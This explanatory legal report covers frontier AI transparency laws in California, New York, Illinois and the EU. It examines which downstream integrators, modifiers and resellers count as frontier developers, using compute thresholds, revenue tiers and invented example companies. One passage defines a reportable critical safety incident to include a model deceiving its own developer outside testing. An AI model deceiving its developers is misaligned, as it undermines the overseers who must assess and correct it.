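# Downstream companies and frontier AI transparency laws: who is covered, and how customers use the laws in vendor questionnaires

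## Background: the laws, the supply chain and the vendor questionnaire

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that train the largest AI models to publish safety documents and report serious incidents to a public authority. California enacted the first one in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The European Union's AI Act imposes broader duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do a wide range of tasks. Few companies train the largest models. Many more put someone else's model inside a product, train it further or sell access to it. Whether the laws cover these downstream companies depends mostly on who trained the model and how much of the training they did.

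Frontier AI transparency laws can affect a downstream company's sales even if none of them covers the company. Large customers send suppliers a questionnaire before signing a contract, and they can ask anything, including whether the supplier has a safety framework of the kind California requires from the developers of the biggest models.

### From the training run to the customer

The company that originally trains a model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is the upstream developer. Training produces the weights, a very large file of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Several companies may stand between the weights and the model's end user.

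A hospital might buy software for answering patients' messages. The upstream developer trains the model and offers it through a cloud platform, a company that rents out computing and hosts other firms' models. The software company buys access on the platform, writes the model's instructions, connects it to the hospital's records and sells the product under its own name. The hospital signs one contract, with the software company. It usually has no contract with the upstream developer and may not know which model the product uses until it asks. Contract terms called flow-down clauses pass duties from one party to the next. For example, the upstream developer's ban on certain uses reappears in the platform's terms, then in the software company's terms with the hospital.

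Most software companies use a model through an application programming interface (API). Their program sends text to servers run by the upstream developer or the cloud platform, receives text back, and the company pays per unit of text. The weights stay on those servers, and the operator can refuse some requests, retire a version or close an account. The software company knows only what the developer publishes about the model and what its own tests show.

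With open weights, the developer instead publishes the model's weights, and anyone who accepts the licence can download them, run the model on their own machines and change it. The developer cannot recall the copies and normally does not learn what people do with them. Downloaders control their copies and take on work such as hosting, security and filtering against misuse. The state laws treat both routes as release. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a page in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the statute, under which a company deploys a frontier model if it lets outsiders use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software.

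The term for a downstream company depends on what it does with the model. An integrator puts the model into a product without changing the weights. A modifier changes the weights by training the model further. A reseller sells access to models that others trained.

### How training works, and how to count it

Pre-training is the long first stage of training. Engineers feed the model a very large amount of text in small fragments (tokens), have it predict each next token, and adjust its weights after every batch to make the correct token more likely. The resulting model has broad knowledge but hasn't yet been trained to behave in a particular way.

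Fine-tuning starts from a model's finished weights and continues training on a much smaller, more specific set of examples, such as several thousand well-answered insurance queries, so that the model learns a tone, format or specialty. A small job can take hours, while pre-training takes weeks or months.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This can take far more computing than you might expect from the number of tasks, because the model has to generate every attempt, often many per task.

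Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. The smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability but may take relatively little compute to train. The first version of New York's law covered any model a developer distilled from a frontier model. The amended version dropped that clause, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*.

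Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The state laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. If a chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, an illustrative round figure, it would need more than 3,000 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days.

Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than the threshold. Researchers often estimate training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens the model processes. For a model with 70 billion weights and a fine-tuning run of 20 million tokens, that gives 8.4 × 10^18 operations. A company that did nothing else would have to repeat the run about twelve million times to reach the threshold. Coverage is harder to determine when the further training is much heavier, or when it is unclear whether the upstream developer's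 compute counts towards the modifier's total.

### The four regimes

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives both dates and an effective date of 1 January 2027. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises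 the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Older summaries of the New York law may be out of date because the law has been amended. The December 2025 version had penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, a test based on what the developer spent on computing, an annual audit requirement, and a ban on releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley reports that the amendment cut the penalties to a tenth of those amounts and removed the other three provisions.

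The three state laws now follow the same template. A frontier model is, roughly, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer is a person who has trained one or started to. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report only has to give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

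Developers whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year are large frontier developers and have considerably more duties. The main one is to publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident, to which the model materially contributes, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that no human supervises. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments in the transparency report and, every few months, send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of their own models.

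Critical safety incidents are also narrowly defined. Three of the four types require actual harm, and the fourth is a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A wrong answer from a chatbot falls far short of this definition. Developers must report incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states require them to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

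The EU's rules have no revenue test, and their compute figures are far lower. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* use 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose. The ordinary duties include technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model and a summary of the training content. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission intends to follow them when it enforces the Act.

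| Regime | Dates | Threshold | Who enforces | Maximum penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million revenue | Attorney General; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | AGORA |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; effective 1 January 2027 | Same | Attorney General; reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for filing failures | Wiley |
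| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; effective 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Same | Attorney General; reports go to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | Same as New York | Morrison Foerster |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026; models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | 10^23 FLOP as an indication; 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | European Commission, with its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | European Commission (dates) |

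The civil-penalty clauses in the state laws apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $100 million in revenue still owes the transparency report and the incident reports, but the Attorney General cannot use those clauses against it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* attaches the 2028 date only to the framework and to the annual independent audit, a duty that neither of the other states imposes. On a plain reading, the transparency and incident reporting duties begin when the Act takes effect in January 2027.

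### What changed in late 2026

Most of the recent developments have been in New York. On 10 November 2026 the state opened a registration portal, run by its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported the next day that large frontier developers must register there by 1 January 2027. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. These steps did not change who the Act covers. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide published after the announcement, still gives the 10^26 threshold and the January date, and adds that buying third-party AI does not automatically make a business a frontier developer.

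A proposed bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would change more. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that the bill would impose fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, and would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. Even if the bill passed unchanged, that spending threshold would exclude nearly every downstream company.

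The November coverage gives the same terms as before for California and Illinois. *New York RAISE Act*, from the payments news site The Paypers, reports that California's SB 53 is in force with its 15-day window and that Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027 with audits. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. The definitions would not change unless the Legislature acted on the recommendation.

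The federal government is the larger uncertainty. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, and Cooley advised that those laws would remain in force until Congress or the courts acted. Neither had overridden them by the end of November. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) described the three laws together as a de facto national standard for the most advanced developers, but noted that the new majorities in Congress promise federal legislation.

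The same law firm warned that legal exposure extends beyond developers to companies that deploy or use AI. The warning rests largely on other laws, on data security, consumer protection and chatbots, which can apply to companies that the RAISE Act does not cover. New York, for example, already requires operators of AI companions to remind users that they are talking to a machine. In October 2026 Hochul signed another law, on chatbots and minors, that takes effect on 1 June 2027.

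### The vendor questionnaire

A vendor questionnaire is a list of questions a business customer sends a supplier before buying or renewing. It usually comes from a procurement, security or legal team, as a spreadsheet or web form with anywhere from a few dozen to several hundred questions. Banks, insurers, hospitals and public bodies tend to send the longest ones. The older questions cover topics such as encryption, staff access, backups and insurance. Customers have been adding questions about AI, including which model is in the product, whether the supplier trains on customer data, who tests the system and how soon the supplier would report a problem.

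Most of these questions have no basis in statute, and no regulator collects the answers. The consequences are commercial. A customer may approve the supplier, reject it, or approve it on condition that it fixes something by a set date. The answers often go into the contract as an annex or a warranty, so a wrong answer can become a breach. Many customers repeat the questionnaire every year and compare the answers.

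The definitions in the state laws protect a downstream company less than it might expect. SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk applies to frontier developers, so an integrator that falsely claims on a form to have a frontier AI framework does not violate SB 53. But it has misled a customer who may have relied on the claim, and contract and misrepresentation law already covers that.

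### Four companies

Suppose one bank sends the same questionnaire to four invented companies.

Company A sells a customer-service chatbot built on a closed model, which it accesses through an API. A added instructions, a search tool over the bank's help pages and a set of filters. It is an integrator with 40 employees and has never trained a model.

Company B sells a contract review tool. It uploads 20,000 annotated clauses to the upstream developer's fine-tuning service, the developer runs the training on its own servers, and B then uses the resulting private version of the model through the developer's interface. B is a modifier in the sense that the developer changed the weights at B's request, using B's data, though B has never held them.

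Company C sells a coding assistant. It downloaded an open-weight model whose upstream developer used 6 × 10^25 operations, then used another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which passes 10^26 although neither figure does alone. C has $60 million in annual revenue and a lot of investors' money.

Company D resells access to several dozen models on a cloud platform and handles billing and support. It does no training of any kind. Its annual revenue of $2 billion is above the $500 million threshold, but that threshold applies only to frontier developers.

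## Who counts as a frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws impose duties on a company only if it is a frontier developer, defined as a person who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model whose training takes more than 10^26 operations. Selling AI, using AI or having a large turnover does not by itself meet that definition. The $500 million revenue test decides only whether a frontier developer is also a large frontier developer.

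Company A, the chatbot integrator, and Company D, the reseller, are easy cases because neither has trained anything.

California and New York define "frontier developer" in the same words. Counsel Stack, a legal research site, reproduces California's definitions, and the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) is the codified text of New York's. The enrolled Illinois act, the version the General Assembly sent to the governor, uses shorter wording.

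| Element | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | No definition | Individuals, companies, associations, other nongovernmental organisations, and groups of persons "acting in concert" | Same in substance |
| Training | "has trained, or initiated the training of" | Same | "trains, or initiates the training of" |
| The person's own computing power | The person "has used, or intends to use" enough to meet the threshold | Same | No such words; the training must use computing power that meets the threshold |
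| Foundation model | Broad training data, general output, adaptable to many distinct tasks | Same | Same |
| Threshold | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later training that "the developer applies" | Same | Same |
| Upper tier | Over $500 million gross revenue with affiliates in the preceding calendar year | Same | Same |

### What "has used, or intends to use" adds

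The extra words in the California and New York laws settle whether a company counts as a frontier developer while a training run is still under way. Suppose a company starts a run on 1 March, intending to use 2 × 10^26 operations, and has used 10^25, a tenth of the threshold, by the end of the month. In California and New York it has been a frontier developer since 1 March, because it initiated the training and intends to use enough computing power. The Illinois law does not mention intention, but the sensible reading gives the same answer, because "initiates" would add nothing if a run counted only after it had passed 10^26 operations.

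If the company cancels the run at 3 × 10^25 operations, it is no longer a frontier developer in California and New York, because it has not used the required computing power and no longer intends to. The Illinois text is unclear on this point, but this makes little practical difference because the company has no frontier model to release or report on.

This wording matters more to companies that modify existing models because it ties the computing power to the person. A company that downloaded a finished model can argue that it has not itself used 10^26 operations, however many the upstream developer used. In Illinois, a company has to base the same argument on the verb "trains" and on the phrase about training that the developer applies.

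Illinois also uses the present tense, but a company that finished its only large run in 2026 would have a weak argument that it no longer "trains" anything. Most critical safety incidents would happen after training ends, so a duty to report them that lapsed with the last training step would have little effect.

### A person who trained the model, or started to

The New York and Illinois definitions of a person end with "any other nongovernmental organization", which implies that they exclude government bodies. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, and Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. Neither exemption covers a company spun out of a university lab. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that became the final RAISE Act, contains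 both exemptions.

Training by contract is harder to classify. Suppose a retailer hires a specialist firm to train a general-purpose model for it, and the firm uses 1.5 × 10^26 operations on rented chips and hands over the weights. The retailer did not work on the training code, but it decided that the training would happen, set the specification and paid for the computing. On any ordinary reading it "initiated the training", so it is very likely a frontier developer in all three states.

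The specialist firm is probably a frontier developer too, because it ran the job and the definitions don't limit a model to one developer. The cloud company that rented out the chips has the strongest case for not being one, because it supplied computing power but didn't choose the data or start the run. The retailer and its contractor can agree by contract which of them writes the transparency report, but that would not remove the other's statutory duty.

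The retailer would still count as a frontier developer if it split the job between two contractors, at 7.5 × 10^25 operations each, because it initiated the whole run. In New York and Illinois, a regulator could also argue that the three companies were a group acting in concert and therefore count as a single person.

Company B also pays someone else to do its training. B initiated a fine-tuning job when it uploaded its 20,000 clauses, but a job of that size is millions of times smaller than the 10^26 threshold. B is therefore not a frontier developer unless the computing power used to train the upstream model counts as B's own.

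A company that buys a finished frontier model outright, including the weights and the copyright, has neither trained the model nor started its training. New York requires a large frontier developer to renew its filing with the state whenever ownership of the model changes, but the definition of frontier developer does not mention buyers. If the buyer instead acquires the whole company that trained the model, that company survives as a subsidiary and is still a frontier developer.

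### A foundation model

A model meets the definition only if it is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. None of the laws puts a number on "broad" or "wide".

A drug company that spent 1.2 × 10^26 operations training a model only on protein sequences and structures would pass the compute threshold. But if the model only predicts how proteins fold, the company is probably not a frontier developer, because the training data and output are both narrow. The model might still be relevant to the biological risks the laws address.

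A company might train a model from scratch on web text, books and code with the same computing power, then sell it only as an assistant for tax accountants, with filters that refuse every question that isn't about tax. The model would still be general, even if the company argued that its product was not, because it was trained on broad data and can be adapted to other work. The company could also remove the filters in an afternoon.

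A coding model falls between these cases, but closer to the tax assistant. Developers usually train coding models on large amounts of ordinary text as well as code, and the models can write documentation, answer questions and plan projects. The status of a video generator is less certain. Its training data may be very broad, but its output is always video, and it is debatable whether making advertisements, animation and training simulations counts as "distinctive tasks". A company relying on this element should record what the training data contained and which tasks it tested.

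### More than 10^26 operations

The threshold counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer cannot avoid it by training with integer arithmetic. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the figure to Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, which set reporting requirements for models trained at that scale.

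The texts refer to the "original training run", in the singular, which leaves it unclear whether failed attempts count. Suppose a company used a total of 3 × 10^25 operations on two abandoned runs, then 8 × 10^25 on the final run. The combined total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the threshold, but on the more natural reading the abandoned runs do not count, because they did not train the released model. A company this close to the threshold would still be unwise to rely on that reading without legal advice.

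An integrator that trained nothing is outside the definition whether the upstream developer used 10^25 operations or 10^27, so it does not need these figures to work out its own position.

### Deploying a model does not make a company its developer

The laws define "deploy" broadly. Company D deploys frontier models under that definition because it makes them available to third parties for use. Company A arguably does too, when the bank's customers type into its chatbot.

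A frontier developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, but deploying a model does not make anyone a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads New York's law the same way, and says the definition excludes companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on others' models.

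Some summaries describe California's law too broadly. A post by Jeffrey Glassman for the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup says it targets any company with over $500 million in revenue that "trains, fine-tunes, or deploys" a frontier model, but that wording does not appear in the statute. Under that description, D would be a large frontier developer, and so would most large banks and retailers. A committee analysis for the California Assembly also supports a narrower reading, describing SB 53 as aimed at developers of "the most powerful and expensive models".

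New York's scope clause may cause similar confusion. It limits the Act to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, but a company must still be a frontier developer to be covered. If a New York hospital uses a Texas developer's model, the model meets the New York condition, but the hospital does not become a frontier developer. Illinois has no equivalent general clause, though its filing requirement uses similar words.

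Using a model inside the developer's own company does not count as deployment, because no third party receives the model. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count either, and Illinois extends this exception to research. A developer's report is not yet due if it gives 20 outside testers an unreleased model to look for dangerous capabilities, but it is due if the developer sells a "preview" to 200 business customers, even if it calls the preview experimental.

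### Revenue over $500 million, counted with affiliates

The revenue test covers all gross revenue, not only revenue from AI or from the state in question. Money raised from investors isn't revenue, so a startup that raises $3 billion and earns $15 million from customers is in the lower tier, even if it has spent more on computing than many large companies.

An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. Suppose a car manufacturer with $40 billion in revenue owns a research subsidiary that earns nothing and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The subsidiary is a large frontier developer from the start because its affiliates' revenue is counted with its own. The manufacturer does not become a frontier developer just by owning the subsidiary, because the subsidiary's training is not attributed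 to it. But if the manufacturer ordered and paid for the work, it may have initiated the training and be a frontier developer itself.

The rule also counts revenue from companies under common control. If a private equity fund controls both a startup that trains frontier models and a supermarket chain with $2 billion in revenue, the chain's revenue puts the startup in the upper tier. None of the three laws defines control, so it is unclear whether a minority investor, such as a technology company with 30% of the shares, a board seat and a veto over some decisions, is an affiliate.

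The laws also do not explain how to add up revenue within a corporate group. Suppose a parent company had $300 million in gross revenue and its subsidiary had $250 million, of which $80 million came from sales to the parent. Their combined revenue is $550 million if internal sales count and $470 million if they don't. The phrase "collectively had annual gross revenues" could refer to either total.

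A frontier developer's tier can change each January because it depends on revenue in the previous calendar year. One that earned $450 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. A company whose accounts run from July to June has to work out a separate calendar-year figure. An acquisition can change the tier mid-year, because the acquired startup gains an affiliate whose revenue last year may already exceed the threshold. If Company C, with $60 million in revenue, is a frontier developer, it is in the lower tier and would probably move up the day a large software group bought control of it.

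### What each tier owes

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Differences between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report at release | Basic facts about the model | Also summaries of the risk assessments, their results and any outside evaluators' part in them | Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format |
| Critical safety incident reports | Yes | Yes | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours everywhere if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
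| No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and none about compliance with its own framework | None of substance |
| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois | The same, plus an anonymous internal reporting channel | No section on it in New York's Act |
| Frontier AI framework | No | Yes, with a yearly review | Illinois from 1 January 2028 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Recipient differs |
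| Disclosure statement and a share of running costs | No | New York and Illinois | Renewal every two years in New York, every year in Illinois |
| Independent audit | No | Illinois only | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |

These requirements are modest for a small frontier developer. The basic transparency report could fit on one page, and a developer may include it in a longer document such as a model card. The startup with $15 million in revenue would have to publish the report when it released its model, keep its statements about catastrophic risk honest, and have someone responsible for incidents. It would not need a frontier AI framework.

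In New York, the 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident runs from a determination that one has occurred, or from when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. A developer that learns such facts at 6 p.m. on a Friday therefore has until 6 p.m. on Monday to report, even if its investigation is unfinished. It can file an amended report later.

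An integrator has no reporting deadline of its own, but it may be the first to see a problem. If Company A emailed the upstream developer clear evidence of an incident, that could start the developer's 72-hour deadline. Both states must also let members of the public report incidents, so Company A could tell the authorities directly.

Illinois and California protect covered employees, meaning staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. California placed these rules in its Labor Code, apart from the developer's publication duties, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). In Illinois, a frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, and may not retaliate. It must also tell covered employees about these rights. These rules apply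 to small frontier developers too, and do not depend on the release of a model, so a startup partway through its first large training run may have to follow them before it has to publish a transparency report.

The most demanding document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages risks from its own internal use of the model. The developer must follow the framework and must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

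Illinois also requires an outside audit. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), state filings and whistleblower duties start a year before the framework and audit requirements. As the law is written, a large developer releasing a model in Illinois in 2027 must therefore summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. Most such developers will already have a framework because of California's law.

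### Who can be fined

The main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the same limit applies in New York to the enforcement powers of both the Attorney General and the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

A small frontier developer must still meet its duties. New York and Illinois both preserve duties and remedies under other law, so a state could argue that a general statute on business conduct covers a failure to publish. Neither state lets private parties sue for a violation of the Act itself. Customers and investors may also ask the company to confirm that it complies with applicable law.

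New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The penalty for not filing is worded more loosely. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the codified text, sets a penalty of $1,000 a day if "any person" develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing. The Act does not define "large frontier model". Illinois has almost the same clause.

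Read alone, the clause could worry Company D, which sells access to many frontier models in New York. A penalty of $1,000 a day comes to $365,000 over a year. D could also wonder whether it risks a penalty for reselling a model from a foreign developer that has never registered.

The rest of the section makes either result unlikely. The penalty applies where the filing is missing "as required by this section", and the section requires it only from large frontier developers. The daily amount runs while "the entity fails to file", which suggests that the entity is the company that had to file. The first item on the form is the identity of the large frontier developer, so D would have nothing to enter. The wording is still careless, and the office could remove the doubt with a short rule. Until then, D can compare its catalogue with the list of filers that New York must publish, though small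 frontier developers will not appear on it.

New York's Act also leaves a large frontier developer free to argue that another person or factor was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. This creates no new liability for an integrator, but if a harmful event involved an integrator's product, the upstream developer could defend itself by blaming the integrator's instructions, tools or missing safeguards.

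### Guidance and enforcement so far

New York's published guidance, as National Law Review describes it in late November 2026, mostly concerns deadlines. Besides registering by the January date, large frontier developers must file their summaries of internal-use risk within 30 days of the end of each quarter. On scope, the National Law Review guide itself advises that training, fine-tuning and material modifications need closer assessment, but it reports no official ruling on any of the harder cases above.

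The state may take action against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson would not explain how, according to The Paypers. The office can also make rules to implement the Act, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Such rules could require frontier developers to disclose more, but it is much less clear that they could cover a company that the statutory definition leaves out.

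National Law Review recommends that companies write a coverage memorandum recording how they classified the model, their assumptions about computing power, their affiliates' revenue, their connection with New York and any exception they rely on. Company A's memorandum would take a few lines. Company C would need its own training logs, the upstream developer's compute figure, and a reasoned view on whether the two amounts of compute should be added together.

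## Whose computing power counts when a company modifies a model

Company C's status depends on whether the upstream developer's 6 × 10^25 operations count toward C's total. C used another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, so its total is half the threshold without the upstream operations and 10% over it with them. All three state laws contain a sentence on how to add up computing power, but that sentence leaves this question open. No court or agency appears to have settled the question, and only California's law is in force so far.

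In the California text on Counsel Stack, the computing power behind a frontier model includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This report calls that sentence the cumulative-compute clause. New York and Illinois use the same formula.

Under the own-compute reading, a company that modifies a model is a frontier developer only if the company itself used more than 10^26 operations to train it. Under the inherited-compute reading, the operations already used to train the model are added to the company's own. The two readings give different answers only when the combined total is above 10^26 and the company's own share is below it.

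Few companies were in that position until recently, because few models had passed the threshold. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first. Extrapolating from past trends, it expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The choice of reading will matter to more companies as developers open these models to fine-tuning.

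### What the wording supports

The own-compute reading does not make the clause redundant, because the clause still matters within a single company. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then spends 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Without the clause, it could argue that only the pre-training was "training" and that it had stayed under the threshold. The clause brings its total to 1.2 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier developer.

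The inherited-compute reading also has some support in the text. "The original training run" is not limited to a run by the same company, and the later changes apply to "a" preceding model, though "its" would have been the natural word if the drafters had only one company in mind. California defines "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" but not "developer" alone, so a company that downloads open weights and trains them further could naturally be called the developer of the resulting model.

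But the clause is part of the definition of a frontier model, and a separate definition determines who is a frontier developer. In California and New York, the definition of a frontier developer depends on the person's own use of computing power. A company that downloads finished weights benefited from the computing that produced them but did not do that computing itself.

The specification includes the cumulative-compute clause, so a supporter of the inherited-compute reading could argue that the person's total must include the original run. This is possible, but it makes the reference to the person's own use nearly pointless. If training a frontier model in any degree were enough, the definition could have stopped before that reference. On either reading, the extra words bring in developers whose runs are unfinished, but that explains "intends to use" better than it explains why the person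 who trains the model must also be the one who uses the computing power.

New York's drafting history supports the same reading. The RAISE Act had a clause on distilled models before it was amended, which shows that the legislature knew how to base duties on the model another was derived from. The evidence isn't conclusive, because distillation trains a different model on the original's outputs rather than modifying the original, and lawmakers may have had other reasons to drop the clause.

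Illinois is the hardest case, because its definition doesn't mention the person's own use of computing power. The argument for counting only that person's computing power assumes that the threshold applies only to training the person did. A regulator could respond that fine-tuning a frontier model is training a frontier model in the ordinary sense, because the model already qualifies as one before the fine-tuning starts.

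Published commentary does little to settle whose computing counts. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the total as including modifications "applied to the model". That paraphrase omits "the developer" and, taken literally, would count work by anyone. But Orrick doesn't discuss the question, and it concludes that only the largest developers of the most advanced models are likely to be covered for now, which better fits the reading that a company counts only its own computing. Davis Wright Tremaine's list of excluded companies doesn't mention those that train a model further.

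The own-compute reading is probably right in California and New York, and somewhat more likely than not in Illinois. It is still uncertain enough that a company with billions in revenue should get advice before relying on it. California's Department of Technology could recommend clearer wording when it reviews the definitions, but only the Legislature could adopt it.

The table applies both readings to five cases. In Company B's case, the upstream figure is an assumption.

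| Case | Upstream developer's operations | Modifier's operations | Total | Own-compute reading | Inherited-compute reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune of a very large model | 2 × 10^26 | 10^24 | 2.01 × 10^26 | Modifier not covered | Modifier covered |
| Further training by a second company | 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Nobody covered | Modifier covered |
| Company C | 6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Nobody covered | C covered |
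| Company B | 2 × 10^26 | About 2 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^26 | B not covered | B arguably covered |
| Very heavy further training | 5 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | Modifier covered | Modifier covered |

### A fine-tune of a very large model

A fine-tune that uses 10^24 operations is a large project for most companies, but it is only 1% of the 10^26 threshold. If only the company's own computing power counts, the company is not covered.

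Under the inherited-compute reading, the company is a frontier developer, and so is any other company that trains the same model further, however briefly, since the clause sets no minimum. Arguing that a tiny fine-tune isn't "material" wouldn't help, because the original run exceeds the threshold without the fine-tune's operations. The company would have to argue instead that so little work did not amount to training the model.

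The results would be strange. A retailer with $20 billion in revenue that fine-tuned such a model for its help desk would become a large frontier developer. It would have to have a frontier AI framework and meet the other upper-tier duties, which the model's upstream developer would already be carrying out. A startup that trained its own model from scratch with 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties, even though it would have used ninety times as many operations as the retailer if the retailer used 10^24.

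A help-desk fine-tune may not produce a "substantially modified" model, and so may not require a transparency report. California's definitions don't explain that phrase. The retailer's duties to have a framework and to report critical safety incidents don't depend on it, and neither does the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk.

Counting the original developer's compute would also be hard in practice, because developers of closed models often keep their training compute secret. A customer that fine-tuned such a model could not work out whether the law applied to it. If only the customer's own compute counted, it would need only its own records.

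### A frontier model with no frontier developer

The case for the inherited-compute reading is strongest when neither company passes the threshold alone. Suppose an upstream developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. It has trained nothing above 10^26, so it has no duties. An unrelated company then adds 2 × 10^25 operations, bringing the model's total to 1.1 × 10^26.

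If only a company's own computing power counts, this is a frontier model without a frontier developer. Nobody has to publish a transparency report for it or report a critical safety incident, though a single company that did the same training would have to do both. That is an awkward gap in a law about large models, but it doesn't make the text contradictory, because the law defines the model and the developer separately.

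A narrower version of the own-compute reading avoids the mismatch. If "the developer" in the clause means the company that did the original run, the second company's operations don't count and the model's total stays at 9 × 10^25, so there is no frontier model either. But the same weights would then count as a frontier model or not depending on who trained them.

Company C is in the same position, but it did a larger share of the work. If the inherited-compute reading is correct, C is in the lower tier, where the main civil penalties don't apply, so misreading the clause would cost it little. A company with revenue above $500 million would have more to lose.

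The gap mainly concerns companies with no connection to the original developer, such as one that downloads open weights. Corporate groups can't easily use it to avoid coverage, because a parent company that split a training run between two subsidiaries would still have initiated the whole run.

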